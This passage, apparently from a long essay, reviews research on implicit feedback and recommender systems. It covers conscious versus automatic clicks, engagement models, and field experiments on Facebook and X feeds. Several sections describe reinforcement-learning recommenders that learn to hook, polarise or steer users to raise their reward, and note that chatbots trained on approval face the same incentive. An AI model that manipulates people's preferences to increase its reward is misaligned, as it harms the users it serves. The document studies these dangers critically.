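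Greene and Shmueli make a stronger argument in the same paper. They suspect that regularities in behavioural data reflect the structure of the platform more than the preferences of its users. If the next video plays unless the viewer stops it, the record will contain long runs of videos. If the only button is a heart, it will contain no dislikes. Designers also choose which events to log and what each event counts as. The record could therefore misrepresent users even if they were fully conscious of everything they did.

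### Four properties that come apart

A person who winks moves the eyelid on purpose and does so to communicate. Someone who shuts one eye to look through a telescope also moves it on purpose, but not to communicate. Many clicks are like this. Greene and Shmueli quote the computer scientist Paul Dourish, who observes that when he presses the button to buy a book, what matters to him is that somebody will bring him the book. He means to press the button, but he isn't trying to tell the shop about his tastes.

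Implicit feedback shows, at most, that the user did not give it as feedback. It does not show that the behaviour was nonconscious or automatic, or that the user would not endorse it. Each of these four properties can occur without the other three.

A man with hypertension spends two evenings comparing blood pressure monitors, asks his doctor and buys one. The shop logs the purchase as implicit feedback. He didn't mean it as a review, but he bought the monitor deliberately, after careful thought, and is glad he did.

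A woman rates films carefully on a website. Without realising it, she gives an extra half star to whatever is at the top of the page, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favoured the stockings on the right. Her ratings are explicit feedback that she reached by deliberation, and only the cause of the extra half star was nonconscious. When a friend tells her about the half star, she stands by her ratings.

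A passenger gives every taxi driver five stars as she gets out of the car. She is aware of doing it and means it as a rating, but she does it automatically, without deliberating. If asked, she would defend the habit by saying that drivers can lose work over a four-star rating.

A user can give feedback explicitly, consciously and after deliberation, and still not endorse it. For example, a cook writes a one-star review of the restaurant that sacked him. He spends an hour on it, knows that his motive is revenge, and posts it for the site and its readers to use. A week later he is ashamed of the review and doesn't endorse it.

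Real behaviour often has several of these properties at once, which is presumably why people confuse them. At a quarter to two, Nora was not giving feedback, was probably swiping automatically, and was doing something she would disown on a Sunday. But each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Even "automatic" can mean either fluent or inflexible. Practice makes people fluent, so that they perform an action quickly and with consistent timing. It can also make them inflexible, so that they carry on when the action no longer gets them anything they want. *Two facets of automaticity* reports experiments that measured both. The people with the most fluent movements responded less inflexibly, and this result held in a preregistered replication. Someone who flicks through clips very quickly may therefore be able to stop when the clips get dull.

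Automatic responses aren't necessarily worse than deliberate ones. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) found that automatic processes are more sophisticated than psychologists had thought, and can use a model of an action's consequences instead of just repeating what was rewarded before. They think this casts doubt on the idea that automatic processes are inherently more error-prone. After years of nursing, Nora might swipe past a quack remedy in half a second, and the swipe would still reflect her judgement.

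### People who swipe on purpose

Some users mean their swipes as feedback. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 people who used Chinese recommendation platforms, mainly Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, where users pick from a page of posts. Twenty ignored or swiped past posts to change what the platform would show them later, almost as many as the 21 who pressed the "Not interested" button. Nineteen started searches for this purpose, 14 clicked on posts, and four deliberately lingered. Twelve stopped using an app for a while or switched to another. One talked loudly about certain topics in the hope that the app was listening.

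Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback. One participant, for example, swiped past posts that bored her instead of marking them, because she thought the posts might not reach people who needed them if many users marked them. Participants used these indirect methods especially when they wanted more variety (24 of 29 instances). They usually preferred the explicit controls for getting rid of inappropriate content (10 of 12).

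The platforms did not always respond as users hoped. One participant lost interest in an anime series and searched for another, but the app kept flooding her feed with merchandise from the first. Another finished a single long video and had to press "Not interested" on related posts several times to undo its effect.

The paper opens with Ariela, a design student whose feed has become repetitive. She skips videos that she normally enjoys. She still likes them, but she is trying to change what she will see, and perhaps what she will want, next week. A platform would probably take the skips as a sign of dislike. So implicit data can contain something like a second-order desire, but in a form that a recommender is likely to misread.

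It remains unclear how often users deliberately steer their feeds through implicit feedback. Li and colleagues recruited active users, 25 of whom were between 18 and 25, and asked them about their strategies. Participants described 58 instances of implicit feedback intended to steer the feed and 105 that were not. These figures count what people mentioned in an interview, not how often they did it. The study is still good evidence that a deliberate swipe and an idle one can look identical in a log.

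### Learning from faces

Facial expressions look like a better candidate for purely organismic feedback, since people frown and wince without deciding to. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to train software on them. Earlier systems had relied on people who were asked to teach with their faces, but the 17 people in this study only watched a simulated taxi move around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid the observers in proportion to the taxi's earnings, so that they would care about the result, and told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. A neural network then learned to predict from video of a person's face which kind of event the person was reacting to.

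The signal was weak but usable. Six of the researchers tried the task, watching the faces next to a disguised version of the game, and only one ranked the events significantly better than chance. The network beat chance on recordings not used in training. In a live test with ten new observers, it inferred from their expressions what the taxi should do, and in nine of the ten sessions the taxi earned more than it would have by moving at random. The researchers also applied the network trained on the taxi game to eight recordings of a robot sorting rubbish. Using the pooled reactions of 14 people, it ranked the recordings in an order that correlated with the true one at 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

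These reactions tracked what people wanted, even though the observers did not intend them as feedback and probably produced many without thinking. This is a problem for the view that such data reveal only an organism's interests. But the researchers knew what the observers wanted, because they were paying them for it, so they could train the network against the right answer. Nobody has such an answer for Nora. If she smiles at a clip of a cat falling off a piano, a camera could detect that she found it funny, but her smile is not evidence of whether she wants to be awake.

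Cui and colleagues warn that others could record people's reactions to adverts or political messages without consent and use them to make the messages more persuasive. They also expect that people who know a system is watching may fake expressions to manipulate it. Their feedback would then be deliberate rather than involuntary, as it already is for some users of Douyin.

### Longer sessions and worse evenings

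Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a platform whose only aim was to make its users happy could still make them worse off. They compare the platform to a party host who refills the bowl after a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

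Kleinberg and colleagues model one user as two decision-makers, system 1 and system 2. They use these names because they are evocative, and say they don't rely on the psychological theory attached to them. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next one. If not, system 2 decides whether to stay.

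Four numbers describe the situation:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the span of the content.
- $p$ is the probability that an item makes system 1 carry on regardless. They call this moreishness.

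A session then has two phases. System 2 stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v - W$ from each. After that the user is stuck until an item fails to appeal to system 1, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. Each of these costs her $W$ and gives system 2 nothing. The expected session length $L$ and the expected utility $U$ to system 2 are therefore

$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad U = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

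If $U$ would be negative, the user foresees this through system 2 and doesn't open the app. Suppose $W = 1$ and $v = 2$.

| The feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Utility to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| After the platform makes it more moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| After the platform makes it interesting for longer instead | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| As moreish as the user will put up with | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

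Both changes to the original feed raise engagement by 60%. One of them makes the user better off and the other costs her more than half of what she was getting. A platform that judges by average session length can't tell them apart. (In this toy case it could look at the spread as well, since one-item sessions would make up 5% of visits to the moreish feed and 12.5% of visits to the interesting one. Real users differ so much in their tastes and bedtimes that this would be hard to interpret.)

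Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness ($p$), the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. As long as she keeps visiting, her sessions get longer as $p$ rises, so engagement peaks at the point where she is about to give up. Just beyond that point, engagement drops to zero, and the platform sees a heavy user suddenly go "cold turkey".

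Making content more moreish isn't always bad for the user, because content that appeals to system 1 may also be more enjoyable for system 2. If each item in the example were worth $2 + p$ instead of 2, utility would rise from 5 to about 6.5 as $p$ went from 0 to 0.55, and then fall. It would reach zero at a $p$ of about 0.9, with sessions of more than 14 items, so pushing engagement as far as possible would remove the whole benefit to this user.

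The result depends on whose utility counts. Kleinberg and colleagues assume without argument that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, which is close to Watson's standard, and they give the impulsive system's pleasure no weight. But Nora was enjoying herself at one o'clock, and if each late clip were worth 1 to her, she would lose nothing in the example's second phase. The model also holds her tastes fixed, so unlike economic models of addiction, it leaves out any effect of tonight's viewing on what she will want tomorrow.

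*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) finds the same mismatch in radiology. Designers train a recommender to predict clicks and hope that it will identify users' preferences. They likewise train a system that reads X-rays to predict radiologists' on-the-spot diagnoses, and hope that it will identify the radiologists' reflective judgements.

### Choosing in a hurry

If automatic behaviour is a poor guide to what people want, algorithms that learn from hurried choices should be worse than those that learn from unhurried ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Automating Automaticity* for one kind of error, bias towards members of one's own group.

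In their first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose name suggested a race and a gender. The researchers assigned the names to the films at random. They told some participants that they had 15 minutes, which was plenty, and others that they had only five, and showed the second group a clock that counted milliseconds. People with 15 minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. Among people with five minutes, the gap was 3.1 points. People chose roughly 17 or 18% of the films that members of other groups recommended.

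Agan and colleagues then built two recommenders, one from the rushed choices and one from the unrushed choices, and tested both on the same set of other participants. The recommender trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, compared with about one place higher for the recommender trained on unrushed choices.

Their second experiment, with 753 white men, complicates this. The gaps in people's choices were small and not statistically significant, and the rushed gap (0.5 points) was if anything smaller than the unrushed one (0.8). The recommendation algorithms still favoured own-group films, by 3.3 places after rushed choices and 1.9 after unrushed ones. Agan and colleagues explain that a ranking can magnify a slight difference. If two films differ only in the name of the person recommending them, and the model predicts that 18% of people will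 choose one and 18.5% the other, the second film is ranked higher every time. This explains how an algorithm can be more biased than the people it learns from, but not why rushing made the algorithm more biased when it hadn't made the people more biased.

The first experiment is not conclusive either, because rushing widened the gap by only 1.7 points. In a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned a larger repeat with 1,600 white men and calculated that even this study could reliably detect only effects of 2.1 points or more.

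Agan and colleagues also audited two of Facebook's algorithms. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens while a researcher recorded the first 60 posts in their News Feed and asked how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those from people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. A similar study of 200 users in India, which compared Hindus with Muslims, found a difference of 1.11 places. The researchers found no detectable difference in People You May Know, the algorithm that suggests new friends, and users say they think more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post.

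This fits the prediction, but the two algorithms do different jobs and may differ in many other ways. The questions also differed, since the researchers asked how much users wanted to see the posts and how familiar the suggested friends were.

Agan and colleagues also compared the behaviour of some of the American users with their stated preferences. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the posts that users most wanted to see, but 59.9% of the posts that they had most recently reacted to or commented on. Agan and colleagues attribute the difference to automatic behaviour. But reacting to a friend's post is partly a courtesy, and people can do it deliberately without much wanting to see the post.

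In a separate survey of 576 adults, Agan and colleagues found that people put much more thought into some of the behaviours that platforms record than into others. For instance, writing a comment takes more thought than letting a video play, and a TikTok formula reported by the *New York Times* added predictions of both into one score. Implicit signals therefore differ in what they reveal, which is a reason to weight them differently.

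### Without priming and ego depletion

Much of the confidence that people act without knowing why came from research on behavioural priming, in which a cue supposedly changes what people do without their noticing its influence. Greene and Shmueli draw on work by the psychologist John Bargh and others on goals that people pursue nonconsciously. Greene and colleagues suggest that algorithms may learn to exploit priming, and that they could also learn to induce ego depletion, a supposed state in which using self-control on one task leaves people with less for the next.

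Both ideas have done badly when other researchers tried to replicate them. In the best-known priming study (Bargh and colleagues, 1996), students unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age and then walked more slowly down a corridor. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed the walk with infrared sensors and found no such effect, except when the experimenters expected people to slow down. Bargh replied on his blog that his experimenter had not known the hypothesis or which words each student had seen (Replication Index, *Elderly Priming*, 2026). Another famous study had found that people did better on general-knowledge questions after thinking about professors. A *Registered Replication Report* by O'Donnell and colleagues (2018) combined results from more than 20 laboratories and found an average effect close to zero.

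The record for ego depletion is similar. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger et al., 2016) covered 23 laboratories, and *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs et al., 2021) covered 36. Both found average effects close to zero. Harmon-Jones and colleagues (2025) argue that many failed replications in research on motivation and emotion are due to "messy methods" rather than false theories. Replication Index criticises their paper as lopsided, but they may be right about some studies. Even so, if an effect appears only when a laboratory gets every detail right, it probably has little influence on everyday phone use.

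Other findings about irrationality have held up better. Astral Codex Ten's *Here's Why Automaticity Is Real Actually* defends two of them, loss aversion (minding a loss more than one values an equal gain) and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together more probable than one of them alone). Neither gives much support to the claim that implicit data are nonconscious. A person who commits the conjunction fallacy is consciously answering a question and may have thought hard about it.

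The criticism of personalised systems does not depend on priming, because a reinforcement learner does not work from psychological theory. It may learn to show a certain kind of thumbnail if that keeps a particular user up late, even if no psychologist has named the effect, and it won't learn to use words about old age if they don't slow anybody down. Ego depletion isn't needed to explain Nora's tiredness at two in the morning either, since she had been awake too long. The model with two decision-makers assumes only that people sometimes carry on with things for longer than they would choose to.

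A critic can't assume that feedback is nonconscious just because it is implicit. Users may know what they are doing, and why, when a platform infers their preferences from their clicks. To show that they don't, the critic needs evidence about the particular signal, such as an experiment in which people respond to a cue and then can't report that it influenced them.

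## How reinforcement learning changes behaviour instead of only predicting it

Nora watches her feed until 2 a.m. on weeknights. The feed may have learned this habit or caused it, and her viewing record could be identical in both cases. A reinforcement learner gets more reward when it predicts users better, but also when users become easier to please, and the reward doesn't show which happened.

### A user who can be hooked

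In this invented example, a feed can show a user only two kinds of item, calm and outrage. A balanced user clicks calm items with probability 0.5 and outrage items with probability 0.4. Each outrage item the feed shows has a 0.3 probability of permanently turning a balanced user into a hooked one, who clicks outrage items with probability 0.9. Every click earns a reward of 1.

The learner in this example counts a click on the next item as 0.9 of a click now, a click on the item after that as 0.81, and so on. Engineers call 0.9 the discount factor. It can also stand for a 10% chance, after every item, that the user closes the app. Under that reading, the values below are expected clicks per session.

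If the feed always shows calm items, the user stays balanced. After the first item the learner is back where it started, with everything ahead discounted by 0.9:

$$
\begin{aligned}
V_{\text{calm}} &= 0.5 + 0.9\,V_{\text{calm}} \\
0.1\,V_{\text{calm}} &= 0.5 \\
V_{\text{calm}} &= 5
\end{aligned}
$$

To value a feed that always shows outrage, start with a user who is already hooked:

$$
\begin{aligned}
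V_{\text{hooked}} &= 0.9 + 0.9\,V_{\text{hooked}} \\
V_{\text{hooked}} &= 9
\end{aligned}
$$

A balanced user yields 0.4 from the first outrage item. Afterwards she is hooked with probability 0.3 and still balanced with probability 0.7:

$$
\begin{aligned}
V_{\text{outrage}} &= 0.4 + 0.9\,(0.3 \times 9 + 0.7\,V_{\text{outrage}}) \\
&= 0.4 + 2.43 + 0.63\,V_{\text{outrage}} \\
0.37\,V_{\text{outrage}} &= 2.83 \\
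V_{\text{outrage}} &\approx 7.65
\end{aligned}
$$

A learner that looks one step ahead compares 0.5 with 0.4 and picks calm. A far-sighted learner compares 5 with 7.65 and picks outrage, giving up a tenth of a click on each early item in return for a user who clicks nearly everything later. Looking two items ahead is enough to favour outrage, provided that the learner can tell whether the user is hooked before it chooses the second item. Opening with outrage then yields an expected 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.02 clicks, compared with 1 for two calm items.

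If outrage items never hooked anyone, showing them forever would be worth 4, and the far-sighted learner would choose calm as well. So it prefers outrage only because outrage hooks the user.

### Short-sighted learners

Making the learner look only one step ahead prevents this in the example only if it never shows outrage, and learners explore. Suppose it picks at random 10% of the time, so that 5% of the items it shows are outrage. Each item then has a 1.5% chance of hooking a balanced user, and after 100 items about 78% of users are hooked. Hooked users click on outrage more than calm, so the short-sighted learner then shows them outrage nearly all the time. It hooks most users without planning to, though more slowly than the far-sighted learner, which would have hooked 97% of them within ten items.

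*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) makes the same general objection, that even short-sighted recommenders change people through what they show them, sometimes systematically and for the worse.

It is also hard to make a learner reliably short-sighted. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study systems that change their own incoming data. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions, or by changing who uses it and what they like. They don't think such changes are always bad, since a collision alarm that works also changes its own data by preventing crashes. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't, and they suggest that hiding the incentive to manipulate users could keep a recommender from influencing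 people in ways those people would not endorse.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether short-sightedness hides incentives from an agent by having it play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the reward for the current move and takes a full point from the reward for the next. An agent that counts only the current move should therefore defect, and the simplest learners did. The researchers then added an outer layer of training that ran many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. When the groups were large, many agents cooperated, giving up immediate reward for later reward, even though each agent's own learning rule still ignored the future.

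A companion test used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, with the discount factor set to zero. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Cooperation looked better than it was because the agent mostly repeated its last move, so its cooperative moves usually followed cooperation and earned 0, while its defections usually followed defection and earned −0.5.

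Ordinary product testing can work like the outer layer. If a company runs several rankings designed for a short horizon for a month, keeps the one with the most engagement, and repeats this every month, it is selecting for long-run effects on users, even if nobody intends it.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that people become more interested in any topic it puts at the top, and that people who like the top article come back more often. These assumptions guaranteed that users' interests would shift, but the outer layer made them shift faster and further. This happened only with learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. With weaker learners, the outer layer reduced the change. The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among different copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from changes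 it had made. This worked well in the games but not in the news recommender.

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, found harmful effects from short-sighted recommenders in a more psychological simulation. Their user has a habitual component, which repeats what has paid off before, and a planning component, which works out where an action leads. The value the user gives an action $a$ in state $s$ is a weighted average of the two:

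$$Q(s,a) = \beta\,Q_{\text{planning}}(s,a) + (1-\beta)\,Q_{\text{habit}}(s,a).$$

The user can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or use social media. A brief visit to social media may turn into a long one, which has unpleasant after-effects. The lower β is, the more habit dominates the user's choices. The recommenders are bandit algorithms, and the standard version gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user declines.

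Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user. With the standard recommender, users for whom most content was addictive mostly came to behave addictively (defined as choosing short-term rewards too often to be following the best long-term strategy). Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. The researchers then paired the engagement-seeking module with one that was rewarded when users stayed away and penalised for prolonged use. When both modules learned from every interaction, users showed much less addictive behaviour.

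This simulated user acts against her own long-term interests, as defined in the model, so she is closer than a merely hooked user to someone who does what she would not endorse. However, the researchers decided in advance which content was addictive and what effects long sessions had, so the simulation can't show how many real people are like this.

### Learning to polarise

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines what it means for a recommender to take advantage of its influence. In the paper's causal model, a recommendation may affect a user's interests, which affect later clicks, which determine reward. User tampering is learnable if the system can increase its expected reward through this chain. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one possible situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended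 after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests. The far-sighted learner in the two-state example meets this definition, because it would show calm items if outrage items couldn't get users hooked.

The definition is useful because it separates using an influence from merely having one. The short-sighted learner hooks people, but if it can tell who is hooked, it doesn't count as exploiting tampering, because it would respond to the same user in the same way even if outrage items hooked nobody. But the definition is also very broad. It would count a language-learning app as exploiting tampering if the app showed beginners easy comedies because these give them a taste for harder films, even though most learners would be delighted. Kasirzadeh and Evans also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, although telling someone a fact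 is a different kind of influence from giving them a craving.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation used Q-learning to recommend 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five kinds of user, the "strong left" user, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever the system showed partisan users an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

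The system learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which polarised them. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists centrist articles. It used the same phases with four kinds of user it had not encountered in training.

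A cruder policy, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though a safer one would have sacrificed little reward. The comparison is slightly flawed, as they partly acknowledge, because about three of the ten random articles would have come from the opposing side. The cruder policy therefore also polarised people a little and gained some reward from doing so.

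The incentive isn't peculiar to feeds. It can also arise for chatbots that developers train on their users' approval.

### Which changes to count

People's tastes change even without software, so a designer who wants to avoid causing harmful changes needs a baseline. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose comparing changes with "safe shifts", which the designer has some reason to trust. They try two baselines, one in which the user's initial tastes don't change and another, called the natural shift, in which they change as they would if the recommender chose items at random.

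Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle. An item is worth more to a user the closer it lies to that user's direction. Users partly adapt their tastes to what they expect the feed to offer. They also choose less erratically in some parts of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving their tastes there. Carroll and colleagues trained short-sighted and reinforcement-learning recommenders, then valued the items users had chosen in three ways: by their tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations.

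| Recommender | Value by users' tastes at the time | Value by their initial tastes | Value by their natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning did best on engagement, the only thing most platforms measure. But the items users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. Whether the earlier or later tastes should be the standard is a separate question. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly.

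The penalised recommender was trained to do well on all three measures at once, and it kept users much closer to where they would otherwise have been. The loss of engagement was 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slight, but a platform probably would not, because it is far larger than the gain in watch time that Kuaishou reported as a success.

Because users' tastes can't be observed directly in practice, Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from what users had been shown and what they had chosen, using 10,000 simulated histories of ten choices each. The model predicted fairly well how tastes would change under a random recommender, which was absent from its training data, and ranked the recommenders correctly overall. But it overestimated the total score for ordinary reinforcement learning, at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. A company that relied on such estimates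 could deploy a system that changes people more than the company expects.

The random recommender is also an odd proxy for how tastes change naturally. Someone who spends a month with a random feed sees many things she would never have looked for, and this may change her tastes too. Carroll and colleagues present it only as an approximation. They add that people may change their tastes for good reasons that no list of safe shifts includes, so the method will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

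In each of these simulations, the programmers decided that recommendations change people and by how much. The results show what learners do if they have that influence. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, nobody had measured how often such undesirable influence occurs in practice. They also acknowledge choosing a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive.

### Steering people in experiments

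Trained networks can steer real people, at least in simple tasks. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate the choices that people had made in a task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer the imitation towards a goal, because training it directly on people would have taken too many trials. Finally, they tested the adversary on volunteers recruited online.

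In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, if the chosen square carried a reward. The adversary had to get them to prefer a target square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each square. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time. The adversary placed rewards on the target when people were about to choose it and used up the other square's rewards when they were unlikely to choose it. If someone tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

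An adversary trained against a textbook learning algorithm scored only 58% when the researchers tested it on their model of human choices. So the more successful adversary did well because it had learned the quirks of human behaviour, without being given a theory of them.

In another task, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and refrain when they saw a rare one. An adversary that controlled only the order of the shapes raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. It used the same approach for all 139 participants and received no information about their performance, so this modest effect did not require personalisation.

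The last task was an investment game of ten rounds. In each round a participant could give the adversary up to 20 units, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary, trained to maximise its own earnings, repaid generously at first, then cut repayments sharply once people trusted it. Another, trained to make total earnings equal, left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than random repayments did. Steering people therefore isn't always against their interests, and many participants might have endorsed the second version if someone had explained it to them.

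The 70% figure needs some caution because Dezfouli and colleagues compared it with the 50% that equal numbers of rewards might suggest, not with a group who played without an adversary. The error task included such a group. A more general limit is that hardly anyone cares which square they click. The adversary also controlled the reward for each choice, while a feed controls only what people see. Getting someone to choose the left square is much easier than getting Nora to stay awake before a shift, although a feed has far longer to influence her.

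### Switching a feed off and on

To find out whether a system induced some behaviour, one has to compare what the same people do with it and what they would do without it. If $Y_i$ is how long user $i$ watches, the effect of the system on her is

$$Y_i(\text{with the system}) - Y_i(\text{without it}).$$

Nobody can observe both quantities for the same person on the same night, so researchers randomly assign people to the two conditions and compare the averages. This can show that a feed adds half an hour to the average night, but not whether it did so for Nora.

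A claim about what users would do without the system also needs to specify the alternative, such as a chronological feed, a random feed or no app at all. The same system can induce an extra hour of viewing compared with one alternative and no extra viewing compared with another.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. For three months, the researchers gave consenting users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual algorithmic one. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active on them. Some of the time people ordinarily spend on these platforms is therefore induced behaviour by the definition used here. The chronological feed also contained more political and more untrustworthy content, and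 on Facebook less uncivil content. It did not significantly change users' polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

This was one of four papers from the same collaboration between Meta and independent academics. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concludes that the four papers show the limits of changing feeds as a way to depolarise people. But the papers don't rule out earlier influence from the algorithms, because participants were already using algorithmic feeds before the study.

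Suppose, in the two-state example, that a feed has shown outrage for a year and nearly everyone is hooked. Researchers switch half the users to a calm feed for three months. Because the change is permanent, both groups stay hooked, and a comparison of their tastes finds no effect, even though the feed caused the whole change. To detect the effect, the researchers would have to show the outrage feed to people who hadn't seen it before.

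*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with X users. In the summer of 2023, 76% of the participants were using X's algorithmic feed and 24% its chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

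Switching on X's algorithmic feed changed both behaviour and attitudes. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the algorithm used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Those who switched also gave more priority to issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25% against 20%) and 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, they moved slightly in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations.

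Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on political attitudes, even though that part of the experiment was about three times as large. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other side, or how satisfied they were with their lives.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's effect on whom people follow. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. Afterwards, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A user who turns the algorithm off keeps following the accounts it led her to. This resembles the hooked state, except that it is stored in a list of accounts that she can edit, and she deliberately followed each one.

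This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because people had chosen their original feed, and those who had chosen the chronological one may have been unusually responsive to the change. Gauthier and colleagues found that differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics did not explain the asymmetry, but they accept that personality differences might.

In another experiment, researchers used a browser extension to move hostile partisan and anti-democratic posts up or down in X's algorithmic feed. This changed how people felt about the other side, so the order of posts can affect these feelings, even though X's own algorithm had no detectable effect on them. Studies in which people left Facebook altogether provide weaker evidence of a similar influence. Leaving in 2018 reduced polarisation, but the effect of leaving during the 2020 election on votes for Trump did not meet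 the researchers' own threshold for significance. By contrast, studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence that their algorithms trap people in filter bubbles, where they see mostly views like their own.

None of these field experiments isolates reinforcement learning, because they compare a whole ranking system, whatever methods it uses, with a feed sorted by time or with no feed. X's algorithm may have changed people's opinions as a by-product of promoting popular posts, without the change increasing later engagement. RecoMind comes closest to a direct comparison. Its learner, which planned over a session, produced more long watches than a greedy one. But a planner can also do better by saving a good video until the viewer's interest flags, without changing what the viewer wants. Showing that a real platform exploits tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense would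 require knowing what it would have learned from users it couldn't influence, and such users are available only in simulations.

The evidence is strongest that algorithmic feeds make people spend more time on some platforms. There is also some good evidence that one such feed shifted political opinions. No field study has shown that a recommender learned to change its users because changing them increased its reward, but the simulations give good reason to look for this.

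### How comparisons go wrong

A large difference between two groups of users may not reflect any change in individuals. Suppose half of an app's users watch 20 minutes a night and the other half watch 60, for an average of 40. If a new ranking drives all the light users away, the average rises to 60, although nobody watches more than before. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, the audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. To avoid mistaking departures for changes in behaviour, researchers have to assign people at random and keep track of everyone they assigned, including those who leave.

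People can also self-select by dropping out of an experiment. In the X study, 22.7% of those who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. The researchers checked that this difference could not explain their results. They also compared people by the feed they were assigned rather than the one they used, because about 15% said they hadn't mostly kept to their assigned feed, and excluding them would have reintroduced self-selection.

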